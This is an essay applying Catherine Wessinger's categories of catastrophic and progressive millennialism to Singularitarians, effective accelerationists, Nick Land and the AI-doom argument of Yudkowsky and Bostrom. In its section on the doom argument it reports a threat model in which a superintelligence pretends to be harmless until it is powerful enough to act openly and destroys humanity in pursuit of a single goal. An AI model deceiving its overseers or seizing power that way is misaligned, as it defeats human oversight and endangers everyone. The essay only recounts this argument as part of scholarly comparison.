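# Wessinger's catastrophic and progressive millennialism applied to AI doom and accelerationism

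## Wessinger's two types of millennialism and how she revised them

Some people who follow artificial intelligence expect it to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless its makers stop or change course, a forecast called AI doom. Others expect it to transform human life for the better. Among them, Singularitarians think machines will soon surpass human intelligence, and accelerationists want to build them as fast as possible. Commentators have compared both camps to religious movements that await the end of the present world, and they often rely on a distinction between two kinds of such movements.

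Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religions at Loyola University New Orleans, gave that distinction its most general form. Her subject is millennialism, roughly the belief that a group of people will soon pass together into salvation. In what she calls catastrophic millennialism, the present world must perish first, while in progressive millennialism people build the new world by following a higher plan. Many commentators on AI use older Christian terms or words of their own, so the differences between their terms and hers matter.

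### Why she gave up the Christian terms

The older terms, premillennialism and postmillennialism, come from Christian readings of the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. Premillennialists expect Christ to return before the thousand years, destroy the present world, defeat Satan and set up God's kingdom. Postmillennialists expect Christians to build the kingdom according to God's plan, and Christ to return once they have finished. In the early 1980s, when Wessinger was writing her dissertation, scholars assumed that only premillennialism could include a messiah, meaning someone whom God or another superhuman power has equipped to create the kingdom.

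Annie Besant (1847–1933), the subject of Wessinger's dissertation, did not fit the existing categories. Besant was a British atheist lecturer and union organiser who joined the Theosophical Society, moved to India and led the society from 1907. Theosophists held that hidden "Masters" guide humanity's evolution toward a civilisation founded on altruism, and Besant believed firmly in progress. From 1908 she also lectured on the coming of a "World-Teacher", who would speak through a young Indian, Jiddu Krishnamurti, and whose message would enable people to create a "New Civilization". In 1929 Krishnamurti dissolved the order that had formed around him, but Besant kept believing in him until she died. *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (Wessinger 2024) attributes her belief in a messiah to disappointment that humanity kept failing to improve, since the World-Teacher allowed her to go on thinking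 that it would. Her outlook was close to postmillennialism, yet it had a messiah. Wessinger first named this pattern "progressive messianism" and later progressive millennialism.

She also wanted terms that would apply outside Christianity. Anthropologists were already writing about millenarian movements with no connection to it, and the prefixes in "premillennialism" and "postmillennialism" have no meaning where nobody expects Christ. In *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, a comparative study of groups caught up in violence, Wessinger (2000) called the two Christian terms "obscure and misleading". She kept the word "millennialism", although it originates in Revelation, because other scholars already used it across cultures.

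Wessinger (2005), in the encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements*, matches catastrophic millennialism to the premillennial pattern and progressive millennialism to the postmillennial one. On her scheme, a Christian premillennialist is a catastrophic millennialist, but a catastrophic millennialist need not be Christian.

### From Norman Cohn's definition to hers

Wessinger started from the definition by Norman Cohn, a historian of revolutionary movements in medieval and Reformation Christianity. Cohn described millenarianism as belief in a salvation that is collective (the faithful enjoy it as a group), terrestrial (it happens on this earth), imminent (it comes soon and suddenly), total (it brings perfection rather than mere improvement), and accomplished by supernatural agencies.

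Wessinger loosened three of the five in response to new religious movements. Salvation need not be terrestrial. The members of Heaven's Gate, who killed themselves near San Diego in 1997, expected to board a "mother ship" and never hoped for an earthly paradise. Salvation is also not always total. Nor must it be supernatural. In her 2005 entry, Wessinger points out that extraterrestrials had increasingly taken over the roles of God, angels and devils, and that believers in UFOs expected the great change to follow natural laws. She therefore uses the term "superhuman", which covers both gods and aliens.

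Her own definition sets four conditions, and one can check a movement against each.

- *Imminence.* Believers expect the transition soon.
- *Collective salvation.* A group will reach lasting well-being, on earth, in heaven or in some mixture of the two. The group may be a small elect or everyone. Destruction by itself is not enough, and Wessinger separates millennialists from fatalists, who think that destruction is inevitable and see no better world beyond it.
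- *An end to human limitations.* The "unpleasant limitations of the human condition" will disappear, which is a larger promise than reform or prosperity.
- *A superhuman agent or plan.* A divine or superhuman agent brings the salvation about, either alone or with the help of people who work to its will and plan. People pursuing a purely human project do not meet this condition, however grand the project.

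The last condition is the hardest to apply to secular movements. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), an article in a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic movements, calls Wessinger's definition influential and notes that it includes "secular" cases such as UFO movements. The dictionary itself counts secular movements and individuals as millenarian, especially when they implicitly draw on religious themes, and its examples include strands of Marxism. This usage covers many more people than Wessinger's wording does.

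### The two types as she first defined them

Wessinger (1998), a draft of *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, defined both types in almost the same terms as the published book. Catastrophic millennialism rests on a pessimistic view of humanity and society. Its believers think people are so corrupt and sinful that the world as they know it must be destroyed and made anew. God or other superhuman agents, such as space aliens, will do this, perhaps with human help. Progressive millennialism rests on an optimistic view of human nature that became widespread in the nineteenth century. Its believers think people can bring about the millennial kingdom without a catastrophe by doing social work in harmony with the divine will.

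Catastrophic and progressive millennialists are both certain that a divine or superhuman plan exists, and both feel that the kingdom is close. Either may or may not have a messiah. Wessinger distinguishes them by whether they think humanity contains enough good to reach the kingdom without violent destruction. A catastrophic millennialist must therefore do more than predict a disaster. They must also believe that a better world requires the disaster because humans are depraved.

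Wessinger's scheme also includes radical dualism, a view of the world as a battleground between good and evil and between "us" and "them", which turns particular people into enemies. In the 1998 draft and the 2000 book, she treated it as inherent in catastrophic millennialism. In the 2005 entry, she claimed only that a rigid dualism "may be associated" with the type. She never thought it was unique to millennialists, and also found it in police officers, soldiers, reporters and campaigners against "cults".

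The other term is ultimate concern. Robert Baird, a historian of religions, took the phrase from the theologian Paul Tillich and used it to mean whatever matters most to a person. Wessinger applies it to groups as well. For the residents of Jonestown, the settlement of Jim Jones's Peoples Temple in Guyana, the ultimate concern was keeping their community together. She observes that many people would pragmatically change their ultimate concern if their lives were at stake, but the groups in her book included people willing to kill or die for theirs. Her explanation of violence centers on believers who feel persecuted and see their ultimate concern failing.

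A group can also change type. Wessinger argues that if it prospers and has some success in building its kingdom, its expectations of catastrophe may fade and progressive ones may become more prominent. If outsiders oppose it, its expectations may become more catastrophic. The 2005 entry's example is the Holy Order of MANS, which began among Californian hippies in the 1960s with hopes of a New Age. Its expectations grew more catastrophic as anticult campaigners attacked it and as it adopted Eastern Orthodox Christianity.

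Richard Landes, a historian at Boston University, described the mechanism a little differently in an online roundtable for the American television documentary *Apocalypse!*, made by Frontline, shortly before 2000. He treated the pre- and postmillennial outlooks as two poles between which believers improvise to keep their hopes alive. Believers find it easy to be gradualists while events seem to support their hopes, and are more tempted to give up gradualism when events do not. In the same discussion, the political scientist Michael Barkun agreed that pessimists and optimists pick the doctrine that suits them, but wondered whether a society full of images of catastrophe also makes its people fatalistic. If so, a person's type may reflect the surrounding culture more than a private view of human nature.

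### Progressive need not mean peaceful, liberal or gradual

After her work on Besant, Wessinger assumed that progressive millennialists would be peaceful people who worked in education and social reform. The 1998 draft includes no violent progressive millennialists. In the Frontline roundtable she asked whether progressive millennialism ever leads to violence, and Landes answered that it does. By 2000 she had accepted this, though she said so mostly in the endnotes of her own book. The evidence came from three contributors to another volume she was editing, and she sets it out at length in the 2024 essay.

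Scott Lowe classed Mao's Great Leap Forward of 1958–1962, a plan to rapidly industrialise China and raise its harvests, as a revolutionary progressive millennial movement. About thirty million people starved to death. Richard Salter classed the Khmer Rouge the same way. They ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, abolished private property and drove city dwellers into farming communes. About two million people died from hunger, overwork and execution. Robert Ellwood pointed out that the Nazis also believed in progress and killed people they saw as obstructing the Third Reich. Believers in such movements kill because they think progress is too slow and someone is in its way. In some of these movements, Ellwood wrote, revolution becomes a "virtually sacramental rite of accelerating progress to apocalyptic rate".

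These cases explain why Wessinger says that her two types tend to break down in revolutionary movements. Radical dualism, which she had first tied to the catastrophic type, appears in both, along with conspiracy theories about enemies inside and outside the movement. In her 2005 entry, she had already made the stronger claim that revolutionaries of either type have more in common with each other than with the peaceful millennialists of their own type. A movement's attitude to opponents is therefore a better guide to whether it is dangerous than its optimism about humanity.

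The revision also changed the definition more than Wessinger notes. In 1998 and 2000, progressive millennialists expected to reach the kingdom without catastrophe, a definition the Khmer Rouge hardly fit. In the 2024 essay, progressive millennialists see humanity and society as improving, while catastrophic millennialists see them in constant decline. The emphasis is now on the direction of history rather than how the transition happens. The communist cases also fit the fourth condition poorly. Wessinger does not explain what superhuman plan Mao or Pol Pot thought they were following, and a supposed law of historical progress is perhaps the nearest candidate.

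"Progressive" has no political meaning either. Wessinger's example is the New Apostolic Reformation, a movement of American Pentecostal Christians who believe in progress and are socially and politically very conservative. They hope the United States will enforce Old Testament laws and the Christian kingdom will spread from there to other countries.

Gradualism is harder to reconcile with Wessinger's definition of millennialism. She had assumed that progressive millennialists, like Besant, share the urgency of catastrophic ones. Then Uri Kaplan, a scholar of Korea, described a movement known in English as the Rectified Confucian Way. Its members teach that the Confucian millennium began in 1988 and will slowly reach its full form through family rituals and camps where children learn Confucian etiquette. Wessinger concludes from this case that peaceful progressive movements can be gradualist,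 though they need not be. Yet her definition, in the same essay, still requires an imminent transition, a condition that is less strict than it looks. One could argue that a millennium already under way meets this condition, but she does not make that argument.

### Averting the catastrophe, or putting it off

Some believers expect a catastrophe but think they can stop it, which Wessinger calls avertive apocalypticism. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, members of the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American New Age church, chanted "decrees" to ward off nuclear war. The Baysiders, Catholic followers of a New York visionary, prayed the rosary to hold back divine punishment. When believers also expect collective salvation to follow once they have averted the disaster, she uses the folklorist Daniel Wojcik's term, avertive millennialism.

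Wessinger's labels describe patterns of belief, and a single movement can show several. She classifies Nazism as avertive apocalypticism, avertive millennialism and revolutionary progressive millennialism, because the Nazis believed that Jews would destroy the Germans unless Germans killed them first, and that a German salvation on earth would follow the murder of Europe's Jews.

Usage of the avertive terms has varied somewhat. In the Frontline discussion, Wessinger proposed "avertive millennialism" for Catholics who thought that enough rosaries could prevent the tribulation before Christ's return. Her 2005 entry treats avertive apocalypticism as a form of catastrophic millennialism, whereas the 2024 essay introduces it as another category. CenSAMM does not distinguish avertive millennialism from avertive apocalypticism. Anyone who applies these terms to a new case has to decide whether the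 people in question merely hope to escape a disaster or expect a paradise afterwards, since only the second group meets the condition of collective salvation.

In the Frontline exchange, Barkun said he suspected that this pattern was a defensive variety of millennialism, one that protects believers from the embarrassment of failed prophecies. If the bombs do not fall, believers can conclude that the chanting worked. This fairly describes how such a belief can survive, but it does not prove that believers adopt it for that reason.

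Other groups keep the prophecy but treat it with less urgency. Jacqueline Stone, a scholar of Japanese religions, describes "managed millennialism", in which believers expect salvation soon enough that their own efforts matter, but not so soon that it disrupts their jobs and families. Wessinger uses the idea for movements that have accommodated themselves to society. The prophecies remain in the scriptures, and Wessinger adds in her 2005 entry that a later prophet can revive them.

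### How scholars received the typology

Reviewers mostly praised the 2000 book. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki placed it among the best on millennialist violence, Thomas Robbins thought it perhaps indispensable, and Gordon Anderson valued its method for judging whether a group might turn violent. Zablocki also made the most serious criticism of its categories. Wessinger had classed four groups as fragile, one as under assault and one as revolutionary at the time violence occurred or threatened. Zablocki objected that with so few cases, nobody can tell whether the classes mark real differences. A reviewer for the library journal *Choice* found Wessinger's interpretations simplistic and too protective of her own discipline, and Brenda Brasher complained of questionable statements with little evidence.

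That objection applies to her classes of violent groups, not to the division between catastrophic and progressive millennialism. CenSAMM finds those two subcategories particularly useful for comparing cultures but warns that they are not fixed and often overlap, which is close to what Wessinger says.

Another weakness is that the progressive type rests on less evidence. Wessinger notes in her 2000 book that none of the groups it covers was progressive, so the book could not test that half of the scheme. According to her 2005 entry, most scholarship on millennialism is really about the catastrophic type, because its failures are so dramatic. The historian Paul Boyer suggested a further reason when he told Frontline that, since the early twentieth century, American reformers had absorbed and secularised progressive millennialism so thoroughly that it hardly survived as a distinct biblical position.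 Its most likely modern adherents are therefore people who would not consider themselves religious.

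## Singularitarians and accelerationists compared with progressive millennialism

Singularitarianism grew out of transhumanism, a mostly secular movement that wants to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, two-thirds described themselves as atheist, agnostic or otherwise nontheist, and more than nine in ten expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. James Hughes, a transhumanist who ran the survey, nevertheless calls the Singularitarians a "millennialist spinoff sect" in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012). By his account, the Californian transhumanists of the late 1980s expected technology to break up the whole social order soon. The more academic World Transhumanist Association dropped that message, and the Singularitarians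 took it up.

The name "Singularitarian" goes back to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1993 he used "Singularity" for the point at which machines more intelligent than people begin rapidly improving themselves, which would end human-directed history. The best-known Singularitarian, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, puts more emphasis on exponential progress in technology generally.

The current form of accelerationism is newer. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, quotes the May 2022 tweet that introduced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer, posted it under the pseudonym "Beff Jezos". He and his allies want governments to stay out of AI development.

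### The terms commentators use

No writer seems to have applied Wessinger's term "progressive millennialism" to AI. The anthropologist Susannah Crockford comes closest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2021), she writes that the optimistic view of AI "could be interpreted as a form of postmillennialism", in which people create the millennium by gradual action in the present. *Postmillennialism*, another entry in the same dictionary (CDAMM), describes postmillennialism as a Christian form of progressive millennialism. Linking the optimistic view to Wessinger's type therefore takes two steps, and Crockford takes only the first, tentatively. She says that she uses "millenarianism" loosely, for any sudden change that people expect to perfect humanity or destroy it, so her usage does not require a superhuman plan. Gradual action also fits poorly with the Singularity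 she describes, which is a total break with the past.

Other comparisons are looser still. The Immanent Frame's *The Future of the Religious Past* (2026) attributes a "progressive techno-religion" to Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, but the phrase refers to technology as a tool of personal salvation, not to progressive millennialism in Wessinger's sense. Amarasingam's *Transcending Technology* (2008) classes futurology as a new religious movement because it has charismatic leaders, authoritative texts and notions of salvation, but many religions have all three without expecting a millennium.

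In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, a 2023 essay for *The Economist*, the political scientist Henry Farrell compares the quarrel between e/acc and its opponents to a religious schism between a sect that worships progress and one terrified of godlike forces. He calls the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published that October, a Nicene creed for the cult of progress, counting 113 uses of "we believe" and noting its list of "patron saints". Farrell describes these religious trappings but does not ask how either sect expects salvation to arrive, which is what distinguishes Wessinger's types. He objects that the quarrel crowds out practical questions about AI.

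The philosopher Émile Torres also sees one faith with two factions. RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) describes their dispute as a "clash of eschatologies", or doctrines about humanity's final fate. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres finds that the factions want almost identical futures. They disagree mainly about whether AI might kill everyone first.

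### Hughes's typology and his four biases

Hughes had worked out a more detailed scheme in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He defines millennialism as the expectation that a perfect world will replace this one after its destruction, which by itself describes only Wessinger's catastrophic type. He then uses the Christian categories to sort millennialists by what they think humans can do. Premillennialists are generally fatalists who think nobody can alter the timetable. Postmillennialists think the millennium requires specific human accomplishments. Amillennialists believe it has already begun in some institution, as the early Catholic Church taught about itself and some foreign communists believed about Stalin's Soviet Union. In his scheme, Marxists who expect capitalism to collapse through its own workings are premillennial, while Leninists, who think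 history needs a revolutionary party, are postmillennial.

Hughes asks whether people can change the course of history and Wessinger asks whether the present world must perish, so their tests can give opposite but defensible answers. Hughes observes that most Singularitarians treat innovation as independent of human agency, and Kurzweil insists that his trends have continued through wars, plagues and depressions. By Hughes's test that is a premillennial trait, although Hughes does not call Kurzweil premillennial. Yet Kurzweil looks progressive by Wessinger's test, because he does not think the good future requires a catastrophe.

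Hughes ends by describing four biases. Utopian and apocalyptic biases distort what people expect to happen, while fatalist and messianic biases distort their ideas of what anyone can do about it. He grants that each attitude is sometimes realistic.

| Bias | The error | Example | When the attitude is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopian | Excessive optimism | Kurzweil, who admits that machines could destroy humanity but remains enthusiastic | Hopes for a new world order in 1989–1991 |
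| Apocalyptic | Excessive pessimism | Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 urged the world to give up certain self-replicating technologies | Fear during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 |
| Fatalist | Belief that human action cannot affect the outcome | Singularitarians who doubt that wars or bans could stop technology | Extinction by a gamma-ray burst |
| Messianic | Belief that one person, group or project has a unique part in securing the millennium | The Singularity Institute's project to build a "friendly" AI that would protect humanity | The influence of a Gandhi, an Einstein or a Hitler |

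The example of the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky led, comes from Hughes's 2012 article. He says there that his earlier chapter had already classed the institute as messianic, but the chapter does not name it. His main objection to all four biases is that they lead people to underrate collective political action. In the 2012 article he uses this to explain why so many Singularitarians are libertarians, since they see no need for a government to bring about a Singularity they expect to come anyway. Accelerationists are less fatalistic. They fight regulation because they think it can delay the future they want.

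### How soon, and an end to which limits

Singularitarians easily meet two of Wessinger's four conditions, imminence and an end to human limitations. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and by 2030 at the latest. Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045. The technology writer Kevin Kelly noticed that most such dates fall within the predictor's expected lifetime.

Verdon's timetable is harder to determine. He wants civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a whole galaxy. Artificial general intelligence, which he thinks will do most to start the climb, may well be imminent, but the galactic stage is far off.

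Kurzweil expects technology to overcome limitations such as hunger, climate change and death. Adam Becker's chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil's plan to recreate his dead father, which goes far beyond what Wessinger's condition requires. An AI would combine fifty boxes of letters, music and bills with DNA from the grave and memories that tiny robots would extract from Kurzweil's brain.

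### Salvation for the few, or one at a time

Hughes finds a "left behind" story in much Singularitarian writing, like the Christian novels in which God takes the faithful to heaven and leaves everyone else to the tribulations. He writes that most Singularitarians expect to be among the lucky humans who merge with superintelligence, along with other well-connected technologists. Moravec is the bluntest, writing in his book *Robot* that "our artificial progeny" will outgrow us and that any entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten". He thinks this could be a routine fate for humans who stay too long on Earth. Other Singularitarians trust enhanced humans and friendly AIs to treat ordinary people with godlike compassion.

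A belief can count as millennialism even if it promises salvation only to a small elect. According to CDAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism*, early scholars of the subject typically took "collective" salvation to mean the survival and vindication of a select group. Individualism is harder to reconcile with collective salvation. The Immanent Frame quotes a Silicon Valley programmer, known as "Reason", who promised that "everybody who wants to become a god will become a god". Millions of people might each become immortal without being saved as a group, much as millions of patients can recover from the same disease. Kurzweil's hoped-for reunion with his father is also private.

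Wessinger requires only that salvation be for a group, however, and some Singularitarian hopes are plainly collective. The futurist John Smart expects a "Global Brain" in which all humans and machines join in one intelligence, and Kurzweil expects the universe itself to become intelligent.

### Progress, evolution and capital as a superhuman plan

Progressive millennialists need a superhuman plan or agent to work with. For Kurzweil, exponential progress fills this role. Aleteia's *The Prophet of Silicon Valley* (2013) explains that transhumanists tend to fit all human and natural history into a single mathematical pattern. Kurzweil divides cosmic evolution into six epochs, with the Singularity at the end of the fifth. In Crockford's comparison with Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, evolution replaces God as creator of the new kingdom, and technology replaces divine will as what drives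 history. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology similarly reports that transhumanists regard technological advance as part of a larger unfolding of intelligence. Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, compares Kurzweil with the philosopher Hegel and the Jesuit palaeontologist Teilhard de Chardin, who also saw a cosmic purpose behind history. Bess judges such visions metaphysical and "grounded in faith".

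Kurzweil meets Wessinger's condition of a superhuman plan only to the extent that he thinks Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every eighteen months, expresses a destiny. A cosmic purpose could count as such a plan, but the law itself only describes what engineers have achieved, and nobody can take instructions from it. Some historians of technology also object that Kurzweil ignores trends that stalled.

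Verdon comes closer to progressive millennialism. In Torres's reconstruction, his argument begins with the second law of thermodynamics, by which the universe moves toward maximum disorder. Drawing on a speculative theory by physicist Jeremy England, Verdon says life arose because it speeds this up by turning usable energy into unusable energy. Intelligent creatures do so faster, and companies and capitalism, which he regards as superhuman intelligences, do so faster still. He concludes that people should go along with the "will of the universe" and build ever more powerful technology. The e/acc movement calls the goal the "technocapital singularity".

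Torres, a hostile critic, doubts that Verdon understands Jeremy England's physics and points out that facts about the universe cannot settle what people ought to do. Errors in physics or ethics would not stop a view from fitting Wessinger's definition of progressive millennialism, though. Verdon believes that something superhuman has a direction, that people can help or obstruct it, and that they have a duty to help.

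One could also treat the future superintelligence itself as the superhuman agent. An AI that abolished death would surely qualify, and Hughes calls the Singularity Institute's project an attempt to build a literal "deus ex machina". But people would have to build it first, and until then it could not guide them, whereas Annie Besant thought that her Masters already existed and could guide her work.

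Wessinger's own cases make it difficult to require a real superhuman agent or plan. She counts the movements of Mao and Pol Pot as progressive, although the closest thing they had to a superhuman plan was a supposed law of history. A scholar who accepts that classification has little reason to exclude Kurzweil or Verdon, because the stricter requirement would exclude all four.

Some religious transhumanists fit the category without such leniency. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, in a 2006 document that Hughes quotes, draws parallels between the Singularity and the Millennium of Mormon prophecy. In its account, both are near, both transform bodies and extend lives indefinitely, and human work may contribute to both. Resurrection may even be an ordinance that people perform for each other. This is nearly a textbook case of progressive millennialism, and a better one than Kurzweil. Burning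 Shore's *God is a Fiery Accelerant* describes a Christian accelerationism emerging around San Francisco that aims for a "galactic New Jerusalem".

### Optimism about people, or about machines

Singularitarians differ slightly from Wessinger's progressive millennialists, who are optimistic about human nature. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion whose work Crockford summarises, finds that believers in what he calls "apocalyptic AI" see the present order as ignorant and inadequate rather than morally evil. They therefore lack the belief in human depravity that defines Wessinger's catastrophic type. But if people will flourish only after merging with machines, their optimism is about human ingenuity, and their view of human nature as it stands is not especially favourable.

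Accelerationists rely even less on human goodness. In Torres's account, they expect competition among many AIs to keep any dangerous one in check, so a good result does not depend on wise or kind people being in charge. Someone could therefore hold this view and still think badly of humanity. Wessinger's 2024 essay defines progressive millennialists as seeing humanity and society as improving. That definition fits accelerationists better than her earlier emphasis on human goodness.

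Accelerationists call their enemies "doomers" and "decels". Andreessen writes that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". The idea that progress is too slow and that someone is blocking it resembles what Ellwood found in violent progressive movements, though Andreessen's remedy is to build faster.

### Nick Land and a future without humans

The English philosopher Nick Land is hard to fit into this comparison because he welcomes humanity's replacement. A critical essay in the American magazine Compact summarizes his argument that capital, by its own logic, constantly intensifies development and breaks up every stable form of social life. Nobody can redirect it, in his view, because it absorbs every attempt, especially those of the left. In the final stage, AI brings about a godlike collective awareness that takes over individual minds, and humanity then abolishes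 itself. Land's accelerationists want this to happen sooner.

Land's thought fits Wessinger's idea of a superhuman plan better than Kurzweil's does. In Land's account, history has a preordained goal that justifies everything leading up to it, which is a fair secular equivalent of such a plan. His account doesn't fit her idea of salvation, because her millennialists expect a group to reach lasting well-being, and human extinction leaves no group to enjoy it. A defender could answer that the collective awareness is itself the saved group, rather like a mystical union with God. In Compact's summary, people would at last directly experience reality as it is in itself, which gives this reading some support. But that reality would also devour them, which is hard to reconcile with well-being.

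Land does not fit the catastrophic type either, because he sees humans as obsolete, and nothing in Compact's summary suggests that he thinks they are depraved.

Verdon and Moravec fall somewhere between Land and Kurzweil. Torres sees some connection between e/acc and Land, and quotes Verdon and a colleague as professing "no particular allegiance" to biology as the basis of intelligence and life. But Verdon and his colleague also call the loss of consciousness the worst possible outcome, and Verdon wants to spread consciousness to the stars. Moravec thinks of the robots as our children. Verdon and Moravec can be progressive millennialists only if a group's successors can be saved in its place. Wessinger wrote her definition for believers who expected to be saved themselves, and it does not settle whether successors count.

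### What the Singularitarian reply answers

Most Singularitarians reject the religious comparison, and Hughes says they do so angrily. Kurzweil is more relaxed about it, and in *The Singularity Is Near* he included a picture of himself as a street prophet of the end times. Hughes quotes a fuller reply from Wikipedia's 2012 article on Singularitarianism, which he presumes a Singularitarian wrote. According to this reply, the Singularity is somewhat similar to the Rapture but differs in several ways: it is a natural event that humans cause, and its character depends on what they do; its outcome is uncertain; insiders have no privileges and unbelievers face no revenge; and belief in it rests on evidence.

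Singularitarians can object to being called millennialists on the grounds that the Singularity would have natural causes. This is a good answer to Norman Cohn, who required supernatural agencies, but not to Wessinger, who widened the definition to include believers in aliens that obey natural laws. The objection that humans would cause the Singularity is stronger, because people pursuing a purely human project are not following a superhuman plan and so are not millennialists in her sense. But Singularitarians cannot consistently make this objection while also maintaining that wars and bans will not stop the Singularity, because the less an event depends on human choices, the more it resembles a superhuman plan.

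Uncertainty about the outcome matters because the definition requires an expectation of salvation. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* holds that advanced AI could be deeply detrimental to human well-being or profoundly positive. Someone who really believes this expects a turning point but not necessarily salvation, and so falls outside the definition. Kurzweil describes the Singularity as "neither utopian or dystopian" in a passage the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, though his forecasts are much more optimistic than that. In another essay, Hughes describes transhumanists as torn between faith in inevitable progress and the knowledge that each new technology may bring as many risks as benefits. They can cite uncertainty against the comparison with millennialism only when they take the second view.

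The other points matter less. Moravec's late adopters might dispute that insiders have no privileges, and in any case Wessinger allows the saved group to include everyone. Revenge on unbelievers belongs to radical dualism, which is not part of her definition. The reply does not address imminence or the end of human limitations. None of the four conditions concerns the grounds for a belief, so a Singularitarian with excellent evidence could still be a millennialist.

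## AI doom compared with catastrophic millennialism

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute once set out to build one that would protect humanity, but he now wants the world to stop trying. Most people who share the book's forecast are not catastrophic millennialists in Wessinger's sense, although critics often call them apocalyptic or millenarian. Wessinger's term applies to people who expect a better world after the destruction.

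### The doom argument

Ruby Thelot's essay for the Social Science Research Council, *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), outlines the usual argument for AI doom. Companies are building more and more capable systems, and one day somebody will build one that is smarter than the smartest humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who influenced Yudkowsky, argued that such a system could improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far surpassed all human abilities. If it did not share human values, or if it blindly followed a badly chosen goal, people would be in its way and could not stop it.

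A machine could destroy humanity without hating anyone. In Bostrom's example, a system built to make paperclips uses up all of Earth's resources, including the humans, because making paperclips is its only goal. It might also pretend to be harmless until it had enough power to act openly, so good behaviour early on would be little evidence that it was safe.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is conditional. He thinks everyone will die if somebody builds a superintelligence, but he also thinks governments can prevent that.

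### Thelot's six stages

Thelot uses the historian Frederic Baumgartner's definition of millennialism rather than Wessinger's terms. Baumgartner describes millennialism as belief in a coming transformation of society that will change everything. As Thelot reports it, this definition does not include salvation, so human extinction could satisfy it. Thelot also describes six stages that most millenarian stories share and finds a counterpart to each in talk about AI.

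| Stage | Religious or general form | Counterpart in AI, according to Thelot |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | Discontent with an imperfect world | Flawed human bodies and minds |
| Prophecy | A warning that calls people to prepare | AI will free us from our mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | Famine, war or social collapse | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
| Existential risk | Humanity's survival is at stake | A superintelligence that does not share human values |
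| Intervention | A divine figure saves humanity | A researcher works out how to give AI human values |
| Utopia | A heavenly kingdom on earth | Abundance, life on other planets and digital immortality |

But perhaps few people believe all six. The prophecy and the utopia come from optimists like Kurzweil, while the warnings of existential risk come mainly from people who want the optimists to stop. Thelot has combined the beliefs of two opposing camps into one story. Thelot also writes that in the doomers' story the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". Anyone who believed that would be close to a catastrophic millennialist, but Yudkowsky thinks the cataclysm is avoidable and that no human would live to see a paradise after it.

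Émile Torres sees doomers and accelerationists as factions of one faith, which is a better reason for treating them together. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Torres told RNS in 2026 that the two camps are having a family dispute, and that families can quarrel viciously while they "share most everything else", which here includes the hope of building a civilisation across many galaxies.

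Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls the TESCREAL idea highly polemical and says it ignores strands in the history of AI that do not fit. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community that formed around Yudkowsky's web forum LessWrong, objects that Torres lumps together people with very different expectations. Brennan says Marc Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, while many people who work on AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to let everyone live as "immortal superbeings without material scarcity". This objection counts against treating these beliefs as a single family, but it also shows that some of the people most afraid of AI also imagine a paradise.

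### Extinction saves nobody

The forecast of extinction alone clearly meets only one of Wessinger's four conditions, imminence. *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) quotes a 2024 interview in which Yudkowsky said humanity's remaining time looked more like five years than fifty, though it might be two or ten.

The forecast of human extinction does not meet Wessinger's condition of collective salvation. The saved group may be tiny, and it may be saved in heaven, but its members must experience well-being. If everyone dies and nobody expects an afterlife, there is no such group. The forecast also fails the condition that human limitations will end, since the dead do not enjoy freedom from illness and poverty. The milder forecast, in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, fails both conditions too.

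Wessinger's remaining condition requires a superhuman agent that brings about the salvation, or a superhuman plan that leads to it. A superintelligence would certainly be superhuman, but Bostrom's paperclip maker would neither bring about salvation nor lead to it. Thelot compares the superintelligence to the Antichrist, who deceives people and gathers power. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because Christian premillennialists also expect Christ to return and defeat the Antichrist, and a pure extinction forecast includes no such savior.

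Catastrophic millennialists also think that people are too corrupt for the present world to continue. By contrast, Yudkowsky's 2023 warning in *Time* said that everyone would die, including children who "did not do anything wrong", and complained that humanity was not ready. He may have a low opinion of AI companies, but he does not think their recklessness makes the end of the world a necessary cleansing.

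Wessinger's word "fatalist" fits someone who thinks AI will kill us whatever we do. It does not fit people who campaign for a halt.

### Wanting a halt, and wanting what comes after

Avertive apocalypticism, the belief that people can prevent a coming catastrophe, describes the campaigners better, because they think a disaster is close and that the right action can stop it. In her 2024 essay, Wessinger describes this pattern without requiring that salvation follow. If it is classed as a form of catastrophic millennialism, as in her earlier entry, the requirement of salvation is again a problem.

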